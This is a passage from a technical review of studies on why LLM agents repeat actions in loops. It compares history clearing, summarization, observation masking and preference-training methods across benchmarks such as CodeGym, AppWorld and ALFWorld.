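In that case, clearing ended a loop, but the scores in the table measure success, not how often the agents repeated themselves. A better test would count repeats at each point between two clearings. If inertia is the cause, repeats should become more common as the history grows and drop right after it is cleared.

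Wan and colleagues give repetition rates only for two models before any special training. Qwen3-8B repeated its previous action in 22.2% of cases in the maze and 28.1% in TextCraft, and Llama did so in 17.0% and 6.0%. They take this, along with Qwen's higher diagonal attention, as a sign that Qwen has more inertia and therefore more to gain from clearing old turns. The scores don't support this well. Keeping the full history instead of using the window lowered the two models' average scores by almost the same amount, 10.5 points for Qwen and 10.3 for Llama. In TextCraft, where Qwen repeated itself far more often than Llama, the full history lowered Qwen's score by 3.8 points and Llama's by 19.1.

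The measure is also a poor guide to loops. An agent repeats its previous action at every step when it walks down a straight corridor, but never when it keeps alternating between right and left.

### Starting an agent in a loop

The most useful experiment on repetition uses that second pattern. Wan and colleagues placed an agent at a fixed position in the maze and gave it one of two four-step histories. In the good history, the agent had moved left, left, up and up, directly to its current position. In the bad one, it had moved right, left, right and left, wasting four steps. The goal and the available moves were also the same in both cases. Each agent had 60 steps to reach the goal, and the researchers ran 64 attempts.

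After the bad start, agents with a six-turn window scored 3.1, or about two successes in 64 attempts, while agents with clipping scored 32.8, or about 21 successes. Agents did worse after the bad start than after the good one under every policy, so four old steps were enough to change how they behaved over the next 60.

The six-turn window fails to stop the repetition even though the four planted steps drop out of it early in the run. If the agent has copied the pattern by then, the window contains new copies that it can imitate. Deleting the oldest turn at each step never breaks this cycle, but clipping to one turn does, because a single step to the right does not form a back-and-forth pattern.

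Results after the good and bad starts may differ partly because the good history shows the agent a route that made progress. This doesn't affect the comparison between the window and clipping, since both followed the same bad start. But clipping still failed in about two thirds of attempts, and the experiment covers only one maze position, in an environment where the agent needs little memory.

Shortening the context without regard to turns did not bring the same benefit. With StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and a sliding window of recent ones, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.6 over the eight tasks, about the same as with its full history. The 2,048-token window could split a turn, which may itself have lowered the score.

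### Do summaries help because they clear the context?

When a harness summarizes, it clears old turns and adds a summary. Wan and colleagues claim that most of the benefit comes from the clearing. Across the eight tasks, adding a summary lowered the average by 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.3 for Llama and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. In ALFWorld, summaries helped all three models by 1.7 to 3.3 points, as one would expect in a task that needs memory.

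The second test used BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A search agent, Tongyi Deep Researcher, attempted 128 of them twice under each policy. The agent continued from the same first twelve steps under every policy, which removed one source of chance variation.

| Policy | Score | Answered before the step limit | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
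| Window of 6 turns | 25.0 | 27.3% | 55.7% |
| Clip from 12 turns to 0 | 25.0 | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| The same, with summary | 27.7 | 63.7% | 37.4% |
| Clip from 12 turns to 6 | 29.3 | 30.9% | 61.0% |
| The same, with summary | 28.1 | 30.8% | 63.3% |

The standard errors are between 1.5 and 2 points, so the summaries had no clear effect on the score. We would expect this if clearing explains most of the benefit of summarizing, but the summaries could also have had good and bad effects that canceled out. When the summary was all that remained of the history, the agent answered early more than twice as often and was wrong more often when it did. Wan and colleagues found in a small sample of failures that the summaries often stated uncertain findings as facts. Keeping six original turns beside the summary prevented the increase in early answers.

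The researchers also chose a summarizer no stronger than the agent, so that it could not do the agent's reasoning. A stronger one might have helped more. Their claim therefore holds for these models and tasks, and it is about scores rather than repetition. Chen and colleagues measured repetition and found that summarizing raised the loop rate.

Retrieving old turns was less successful. SeCoM finds the two past turns most similar to the current observation and adds them to the context. Qwen3-8B scored 62.5 with SeCoM and clipping combined, against 67.1 with clipping alone at the same average length. (The table labels this as clipping to one turn, but the numbers match those given elsewhere for clipping to three.) Inertia could explain the lower score, since similar past turns are the easiest to imitate. However, the retrieved turns also replaced more recent ones, and losing those may be enough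 to explain it.

### Training a model on its own shorter history

Clearing changes what the agent reads. Wan and colleagues also tried to change the model, with a method they call Context Preference Learning. At each step, the model writes one action after reading its long history and another after reading only the recent turns. The environment carries out the long-history action, so both histories fill up with the kind of behaviour the researchers want the model to escape. Training then teaches the model to prefer the short-history action. The loss is

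loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(s | C) / π₀(s | C)) − log(π(l | C) / π₀(l | C))])

where s is the action from the short history, l the action from the long one, C the short history, π the model in training and π₀ the original model. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the loss responds. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as s becomes more probable relative to l than it was in the original model.

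The researchers collected 1,000 pairs from each of the eight tasks, leaving out steps where the two actions were the same, and trained about 0.4% of the model's parameters. The method assumes that the action produced with the short history is better, so nobody has to judge each pair. This assumption is reasonable for Qwen3-8B, given how badly it did with its full history, but would probably have been wrong more often than right for GPT-4o-mini in ALFWorld.

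| Policy during the test | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4 → 59.0 | 48.3 → 47.9 |
| Sliding window | 64.9 → 67.4 | 58.6 → 58.7 |
| Clip | 68.9 → 72.5 | 59.2 → 59.8 |
| Clip and summarize | 68.8 → 70.8 | 57.9 → 58.3 |

With clipping, Qwen3-8B gained 3.6 points and Llama gained 0.6. Two thirds of Qwen's gain came from the maze and WebShop. Diagonal attention in Qwen fell by about 11% with the window or clipping and by 14.5% with the full history. Diagonal attention fell more than overall attention to earlier responses, so the drop was not simply a result of the model attending less to its history. Clipping without training lowered diagonal attention by 7%.

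In these results, lower diagonal attention accompanies higher scores. But training may have lowered the attention and improved the actions separately, since the actions it rewarded were probably better for other reasons too. The model also trained on the same eight kinds of task it was tested on. It may still have learned something more general, because the pairs from Qwen3-8B also helped the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose score rose from 50.9 to 52.7 with the window.

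Training the model to prefer actions based on very short histories worked less well. When it was trained to prefer actions based on one turn over actions based on six, the score with clipping was 70.3, compared with the 72.5 in the table for preferring actions based on six turns over those based on the full history.

### Hiding observations and keeping actions

Observation masking replaces old observations with a short placeholder, such as a note that eight lines were omitted, and keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. If an agent repeats itself because it imitates its own turns, masking should not reduce the repetition, because those turns remain in the context.

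Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summarization on 500 real software issues. Their masking kept the last ten observations. Once 31 turns had built up, their summarizer condensed the oldest 21 and left the last ten unchanged. The table shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
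| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five rows. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose median run lasted only 15 turns, too few for summarization to start or for masking to save much. Solve rates differed significantly from the full-history rates only in the last row, where they fell 4 points with masking and 9 with summarization.

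Summarized runs tended to be longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. For Qwen3-Coder, summarized runs were 15% longer than full-history runs and 13% longer than masked ones. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. For Qwen3-32B, however, masked runs were 13% longer than those with the full history.

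They did not count repeated actions, so the following claims about copying are inferences. In the earlier example, the agent's own text made up 14% of the context after 100 steps. If the harness masks all but the last ten observations, replacing each with a ten-token placeholder, that share rises to 39%. Every old call is still available to copy, and less other text competes with it for attention. If copying causes the repetition, masking should not reduce it and may increase it, while summarization, which deletes old calls, should reduce it.

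Judging by run length, the results with Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash do not fit this prediction. Masking made runs slightly longer with one model and shorter with the other, and summarization made them longer with both. Run length is a crude measure of repetition, though, because a longer run may contain useful work. SWE-agent, the harness in these tests, also removes retries after syntax errors from the history, so some of the failed calls an agent might have copied were already gone. In a test of only 50 issues with OpenHands, which keeps such retries, masking did much worse than summarization with a ten-observation window and matched it only when the window grew to 58.

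Masking worked less well for small models. In *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (Zou, Wang and Hao, 2026), keeping only the last three observations raised Qwen3-4B's average calls per issue from 37.9 to 60.6 and lowered the share of issues it solved from 14.5% to 12.2%. A version of the model trained further on software tasks fell from 27.5% to 17.6%. Copying could explain the extra calls, but so could the agent having to reopen files whose contents the harness has hidden. An edit in this harness must quote the old code exactly, so the agent often has a good reason to look again.

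Zhang and colleagues tested masking with a window of five on search agents, using models of 4 to 284 billion parameters. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 11.7 points to a loss of 4.8. The largest gain came where a good search tool found the evidence but the model struggled to pick it out. Masking led to more tool calls in nearly every setting, sometimes dozens more per question. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the agent had typically spent many extra turns searching and opening pages again, which suggests that a missing record caused the repeats.

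Their attention measurements partly support Wan and colleagues. Across three settings, the agents gave 53.7% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to observations, although observations made up most of the context. Attention to an observation also dropped sharply after one turn. An agent's own words therefore seem to affect its next step more than their length would suggest. However, high attention to a plan may be useful and need not lead to imitation.

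Zhang and colleagues exempted error messages from masking. When they masked the errors too, the share of attempts to open a page that failed rose from 18.6% to 22.6% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.6% in a 9-billion-parameter one. The failed calls stayed in the context without their error messages. Those messages seem to have prevented some failures, although Gumaan found that error messages did almost nothing to discourage repeats in much smaller models. The sample was 100 questions, and a failed call isn't always a repeated one.

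The opposite policy is to keep what the agent has been told and delete what it wrote. Huang and colleagues did this in chat. When they removed the model's own replies from mathematics problems spread over several messages, the model recovered some of the accuracy it had lost. No study in this report has compared the two policies on the same agent while counting repeats. Such a comparison would also need the length control that Li and colleagues used in their chat experiments.

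### Varying the wording of the history

A harness can also keep every turn and make the turns look less alike. Ji (2025) recommends this in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, based on experience with Manus, a commercial agent. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. Ji's team added small variations to the recorded actions and observations, such as different templates, alternative phrasings and slight changes of order.

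This is a report from practice, without test data or a comparison. It fits measurements from smaller settings, because self-reinforcement depends partly on exact tokens, and changing the layout of old turns would also shift the positions that diagonal attention relies on. Variation has limits, because a file path has to stay the same if the agent is to use it again, and a model learns the correct format for its calls from the consistent format of earlier ones. Varied wording also leaves the pattern of decisions in place, so an agent that imitates that pattern rather than the words could still repeat itself.

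Ji also advises leaving failed actions and their errors in the context, because this makes the model less likely to repeat them. Gumaan found that it made models with at most 1.7 billion parameters more likely to repeat them. Manus runs on much larger models, but without counts of repeated calls, we can't tell whether size explains the disagreement.

Rewording old turns costs more than varying the wording of new ones, because the provider can't reuse input that has changed. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, input that had to be processed afresh cost ten times as much as input the provider could reuse. A harness can vary its history and keep this discount if it chooses each turn's wording when it records the turn and doesn't change it later.

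## When does summarizing the history make repetition worse?

Coding agents in everyday use mostly shorten their histories with summaries. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all replace the full history with a summary and build each later summary on the previous one, so a call that one summary omits is usually missing from all later ones. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) cites a count of 13 million sessions with the assistant Copilot, in which the median compression removed 73% of the context. Wan and colleagues judged summaries by task scores, while Chen and colleagues counted loops and found that summaries produced more of them in most models.

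### Loop rates with and without summaries

When the history reaches a threshold, normally 4,096 tokens, the harness keeps the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages. The agent's own model summarizes everything in between, with instructions to include exact values, executed actions and their results. Each agent attempted 300 CodeGym tasks with greedy decoding and at most 30 turns per task.

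Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. With summaries, it looped in 51.0% at a threshold of 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. Cutting off old text at 4,096 tokens without summarizing it raised the rate to 65.3%. The table shows the loop rates of seven models over all 300 tasks. The researchers lowered the threshold to 1,400 tokens for the Gemini models because they finish in fewer tokens.

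| Model | Full history | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The looping rate rose in six of the seven models, though the 2-point rise for Flash-Lite could be due to chance. Llama already looped in 44% of runs with its full history and did not loop more often with summaries. Summaries also lowered the three Qwen models' task success by between 6.6 and 9.0 percentage points.

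Chen and colleagues' main chart shows a larger effect for Gemini because it compares all full-history runs with only those summarized runs that grew long enough to trigger a summary. In that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping rate rose from 21.3% to 61.9%, a factor of 2.9. But long runs loop more even without a summary. On the same 139 tasks as those summarized runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of its full-history runs, which reduces the factor to 1.9. Even this may be too high, since looping makes a run longer and therefore more likely to trigger a summary. The figures in the table avoid that problem, but they understate the effect of a summary because they include short runs in which the harness never summarized anything.

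### Deleting the record of one call

To find out why summaries have this effect, the researchers took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's summarized runs where the agent was about to act. At each point, they sampled eight next actions from a context that included the agent's last completed call and its observation, and eight from the same context with both removed. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time when the context included it and 48.8% of the time when it didn't. The researchers chose the points before sampling, so they weren't selecting places where the agent was prone to loop.

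The 48.8% figure is less surprising than it looks, because deleting the last step leaves in place the context that led to it. The figure therefore mostly measures how often the model makes the same choice twice. The harness would also never delete this call, because it keeps the six latest messages. The test measures how strongly a record of an action discourages the model from repeating it, but not how often summarizing removes that record.

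Another test used 150 points where the agent had looped. The researchers varied the form of the record, kept all contexts the same length, and sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

| What the context contained | Share of samples that repeated the call |
|---|---|
| The original call and its observation | 15.3% |
| One line stating the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same line inside the summary | 16.5% |
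| The result, without the fact that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| No record | 43.3% |

Because the lengths match, a shorter context can't explain the effect of deletion. The table is also evidence against copying at these points, since the agent repeated the call about as often after rewording removed the exact text from the record. By contrast, in Gumaan's free runs with a much smaller model, replacing a failed call with a description halved the share of failures that were exact repeats.

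A third test compared the repeat rate with the rate before the agent had first made the call, which was 73.7%. The rate was 4.9% straight after the call and 16.5% at the later point where the agent had looped. Deleting the record at that point raised it to 53.3%. The record therefore made the call less likely than it had originally been. The drop from 73.7% to 16.5% is a corrective gain of about +1.5 nats, in the terms Gumaan uses for failed calls, whereas his small models had large negative gains. The comparison is loose because his calls had failed and the models would hardly ever have chosen them, but it shows that the sign of the gain isn't the same for every model and every call.

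The agent could also tell wasteful repeats from useful ones to some extent. At 80 other points, repeating an earlier call was reasonable because that call had returned something different, and there the record lowered the repeat rate only from 64.8% to 51.7%.

### Loops on calls the agent can still see

Missing records explain the loops that summarizing adds, but agents also repeat calls that are still in the context. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the context at every step and checked whether each repeated call was still there word for word. In 25.2% of the summarized runs, the agent repeated at least one call that was still there. In another 32.1%, every repeated call had already been summarized. The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history, so summarizing seems to add a second group of loops to those that would have happened anyway.

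This is compatible with an agent repeating its last call only 3.3% of the time when it can see the record, because the chance of a repeat accumulates over many steps. At 3.3% per step, about 37% of runs with 14 opportunities would contain at least one such repeat.

Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summary did not prevent the added loops, as it should have if losing the record caused them. Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0% of runs when the summary included a trace of every call, 54.0% when it warned against past actions, and 62.7% when it came with a ledger of actions already tried. Each of these three figures comes from a single set of 300 runs, with a standard error of about 3 points, so none differs clearly from the 57.3% with ordinary summaries. Retrieving old turns from a searchable memory did better, at 42.7%, but still worse than keeping the whole history.

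Chen and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that the agent often fails to use a record it has. But their tests show that one accurate line about the relevant call works nearly as well as the original. With a ledger, the agent has to pick out that line among many others. The ledger also puts the text of old calls back into the context, where the agent can copy it. The loop rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

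Blocking repeated calls did not make the agent less likely to propose them either. When the harness refused any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning, Qwen3-8B still proposed such a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Changing the history still left many loops, so Chen and colleagues trained the model instead. Their method, DeLoop, takes its training examples from the agent's own runs. When the agent loops and later does something else, DeLoop uses the looping action as the rejected example and the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call as the preferred one.

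One training pair comes from the server search described earlier, in which the agent kept calling `FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(start_row=3, start_col=0)`. The agent later called `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`, which the search needed in order to advance. The pair consists of the context just before the loop, the repeated search as the rejected action, and the `MarkVisited` call as the preferred one. Building these pairs doesn't require knowing whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

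The loss is the one Wan and colleagues used to train a model on its shorter history, with the recovery as the preferred action, the looping action as the rejected one, and β set to 0.05. In one training run, the average log-probability of the recovery fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The recovery therefore gained 92.0 − 7.1 = 84.9 relative to the looping action. Multiplying this by β gives about 4.2, which lowers the loss for a pair with these values from 0.69 to about 0.014.

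So training made the recovery slightly less likely and the loop far less likely. The agent's greedy choices showed the same pattern at 250 points where the untrained model had looped. The share that repeated the looping action fell from 15.6% to 6.0%, while the share that matched the recorded recovery barely changed, from 20.8% to 19.2%. The trained model often avoided the loop by ending the task and submitting an answer, which rose from 3.6% to 24.0% of choices.

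| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

All these runs used summaries. Loops became much rarer in every model, while success rose by about 7 points in the two larger Qwen models and by less than 2 in the smaller models.

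An agent that can't recognize its repeats can avoid them only by taking fewer actions, and Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how many it can take. Suppose the summary leaves the agent unable to tell whether it has already made a call, so that every action after the first summary has at least a probability δ of being a loop. An agent that makes at most ε loops per task can then take, on average, at most ε/δ actions after the first summary. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the limit is two actions.

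Shorter runs do not fully explain the drop in looping. In Qwen3-8B, the share of looping actions at steps 5 to 9 fell from 22.3% to 4.1% among runs that reached those steps. Both the loop and the recovery in each training pair mattered. The loop rate was still 37.7% after training on the recoveries alone, and 41.9% after training that paired each loop with a random action from its own history.

It is less clear that the model learned to use its history better. With the record of the earlier call deleted, the trained Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 20.7% of samples, down from 53.3% before training, so it avoided those repeats without reading the record. It hadn't simply stopped making such calls, because in the context before the agent first made them, when they were still useful, the rate fell only from 73.7% to 61.4%. Later steps in the history may be enough to show that the agent is past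 that point in the task.

When the researchers added pairs from three other sources, the resulting Qwen3-8B also improved when given its full history. It looped in 10.1% of those runs, down from 29.0%, and solved 36.2% of tasks, up from 31.7%. In AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

### Do loops cause failure?

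Runs that loop fail more often. Across six Qwen and Gemini models with summaries, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of non-looping runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs and 12% of non-looping runs failed.

This doesn't prove that the loops caused the failures, because hard tasks lead to more of both. Failure can also lead to looping, because an agent that can't find the answer keeps going until it runs out of turns, and every extra turn is another chance to loop.

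Training cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate by 51 points but raised its success rate by only 0.8 points. The model failed 17 points more often in looping runs than in the rest, so if loops caused that whole difference, success should have risen by nearly 9 points, by a rough estimate. The duplicate blocker reduced the loops that the harness executed to 5.7% of runs, but success stayed at 25.3%. (A refused call still uses up a turn.) For the 8-billion-parameter model, looping looks more like a sign of being stuck than a cause of it. On 164 tasks that the trained version answered quickly, it solved 30.1% of runs in 2.7 steps on average, while the untrained version also solved 30.1% but took 13.0 steps.

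The same sum for Qwen3-14B predicts a gain of 7.1 points, close to the actual 7.2. A stronger model may be able to use the turns it saves. The agreement could also be a coincidence, because training changed other behavior besides looping, such as how soon the agent submits an answer.

### Repeated exploration after a summary

In CodeGym, the researchers compared whole runs. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at what an agent does immediately after a summary. They used the model MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, where an agent can query an application again to recover what it has forgotten. At 590 points where the harness summarized the history, they restored the applications to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either with the recent turns in full or with the new summary in their place. They ran 4,640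 continuations in total.

With the summary, the share of first actions that the applications rejected was 10.8 percentage points higher, and the share that exactly repeated an earlier call was 3.1 points higher. The difference in repeats grew at the second action and stayed above zero through the fifth. This order suggests that the agent first runs into errors and then repeats old calls to recover the missing information. The count includes all exact repeats, even useful ones, because repeating a call is the only way to get back an observation that the summary left out.

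Min and colleagues also measured how much a summary weakens the effect of recent turns. They sampled 24 next actions from several versions of the same context and measured each set's distance from the actions the agent chose with its full history, where 0 means identical choices and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.149 when the recent turns stayed in full, 0.233 when the summary had absorbed them, and 0.289 when the researchers left them out. By these figures, the summary preserved about 40% of the recent turns' influence.

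Agents with summaries were also slow to notice that they had finished. With a limit of 2K tokens, they ended the task at the last decision of a run in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents with the full history and 77.2% for agents whose history was truncated by dropping the oldest text. An agent that does not recognize the end of a task keeps acting, and often all it can do is repeat earlier actions. Truncation also did at least as well as summaries on overall success at limits of 4K, 8K and 16K, but at 2K agents with summaries succeeded more often (72.8% against 42.2%).

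*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same group, tested 197 summaries from 82 AppWorld runs. For each summary, the researchers had the agent continue to the end of the task nine times with the summary and nine times without it. They switched off further summarizing to isolate the effect of that one summary from the effects of any others in the run.

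The run became longer on average in 151 of the 197 cases, when about half would be expected if summaries made no difference. But only 12 summaries added more than five steps, and only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Most of the summaries in failed runs did no measurable harm, while 27 in successful runs reduced the chance of success. The study did not count exact repeats, so it's unclear how many of the extra steps were repeated calls.

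The researchers also report that summaries make an agent unreliable before they make tasks unsolvable, because the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell faster than the share solved at least once. A lower chance of success on each run can produce this pattern by itself. If an agent's chance of solving a task drops from 95% to 70% on each run, its chance of solving it in all three runs drops from 86% to 34%, while its chance of solving it at least once drops only from nearly 100% to 97%.

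### Deleted plans

An agent writes its plan early and needs it until the end, so the plan is an obvious thing for a summary to preserve. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested whether keeping the plan helps when the rest of the history is cut. They ran Llama 3.1 70B five times on each of 30 household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, and in 22.0% when the harness kept only the instructions and the last four messages. It succeeded in 20.7% when the harness also kept the plan, and in 24.7% when the harness repeated the plan in occasional reminders.

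The first version of *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) attributed the 34.7-point drop to the loss of the plan. The revised version withdraws this claim because the harness had also deleted actions and observations, and restoring the plan didn't help. Chen and colleagues still cite the paper as evidence that removing plans sharply hurts performance. The loss of actions and observations explains the results better. The agent wrote its plan before its second action, so the plan could not record which cupboards it later opened or what it found there. In the paper, Mehta and Datta recommend preserving the wider state of the task. They give no margins of error because they lost the task-by-task results, and they did not measure repetition.

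Their other experiment measured how much the plan affects the model's internal state. They replayed the same run with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the model's internal vectors just before each action. The difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, where 0 means the vectors point the same way. The replayed turns included reasoning that the agent had based on the plan, so the version without the plan soon contained much of the same content. The drop therefore may not mean that an agent soon stops needing its plan. The two histories also differed in length.

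### Why clearing old turns can help and hurt

Wan and colleagues' agents scored higher when the harness cleared old turns, but the agents in these other studies repeated themselves more or succeeded less often. None of the studies tested why the results differ, so the explanation below is inferred from comparing their designs.

| Study | Tasks | History after shortening | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
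| Wan and colleagues | Eight, mostly games | The last 1 to 11 turns | Average score rose in all three models |
| Chen and colleagues | CodeGym | A summary and six messages | Loop rate rose in six of seven models |
| Min and colleagues (first study) | AppWorld | A summary and the last turn | Repeated and rejected calls rose |
| Mehta and Datta | ALFWorld | Four messages | Success fell from 56.7% to 22.0% |

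Different decoding settings don't seem to explain why the two studies' results differ. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, while Wan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, Qwen3-8B looped slightly more. Deleting a record also increased repeats when they sampled, so sampling may weaken the effect of a lost record but doesn't reverse it.

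Model size doesn't explain the conflict either, since both groups tested Qwen3-8B. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the rise in loops was largest for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, but similar for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and absent for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama may make little use of its record, in which case it would do little harm for the harness to remove it. Clearing old turns also raised Llama's scores in Wan and colleagues' tests.

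The measures explain part of the difference, because more loops need not mean less success. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature, the loop rate rose by 6 points, but success also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. Clearing old turns could likewise have raised scores in Wan and colleagues' games while making some kinds of repetition more common, but nobody counted the repeats.

The closest comparison between the two studies is a policy both tested on Qwen3-8B, which lets the history grow to twelve turns and then cuts it to six. It raised the average score in Wan and colleagues' eight tasks from 54.4 to 62.1. In CodeGym, it raised the loop rate from 29.0% to 37.0%, while success fell from 31.7% to 28.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. The model and policy were the same, so the most likely reasons for the difference are the task and the temperature.

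Shortening the history seems to help when the latest observation shows the state of the task, and to hurt when the history is the only record of that state. In a maze, the latest observation shows the agent's position. A CodeGym search returns a position but doesn't list the searches the agent has already made. This explanation fits the results for CodeGym and for GPT-4o-mini, which did worse in ALFWorld and WebShop without its old turns.

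This explanation fits the rest of Wan and colleagues' results poorly. In their five games (the maze, Frozen Lake, Hangman, 2048 and Rush Hour), the current position shows most of what the agent needs, so clipping the history should have helped most there. Compared with keeping everything, clipping raised the average score in these games by 14.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 8.7 for Llama and 7.1 for GPT-4o-mini. In the other three tasks, where memory matters more, the gains were 14.2, 14.5 and 5.5 points. The maze alone accounted for more than half of the gain in the games.

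Besides what the observation shows, the amount of recent history that survives seems to matter. The record of a call reduces repetition most straight afterwards, when Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 4.9% of samples, and less so later. Chen and colleagues' summaries leave six messages, probably three turns, so a call can disappear while the agent still depends on it. Mehta and Datta's harness left four messages. Wan and colleagues' clipped histories held six turns on average, and most of what they dropped was older. In a long run, those old turns may sustain repetition more than they prevent it. This would explain how the same model can do better with clearing in ALFWorld and worse with summaries in CodeGym. However, Wan and colleagues' results don't fully fit this explanation, because Qwen3-8B scored higher on average with a single earlier turn than with its full history.

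Gumaan's results and those of Chen and colleagues otherwise look opposed, but both show that deleting a step from the history can make a model repeat it. In Gumaan's runs, a small model repeated a failed step almost every time when the harness deleted each failure. In Chen and colleagues' test, a larger model repeated a successful step about half the time after it was deleted. In both cases the deletion restored the context that had produced the action, so the model made the same choice again, always or often depending on how it picked its tokens. The risk is greatest when the deleted step is the latest one and left no trace in the environment. An agent that has moved to another cell of a maze, by contrast, gets a different observation next even if the harness has deleted the move.

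A direct test would vary only whether the agent can see the current state of the task. In the server search, for example, each result could either list the servers already marked or omit that list. Researchers could run both versions with the full history and with summaries, and count loops and solved tasks. The comparison would show whether seeing the state helps an agent avoid loops when it no longer has its record of earlier actions. Repeating the test with three, six and twelve turns left in the context would separate that effect from the effect of losing recent turns.
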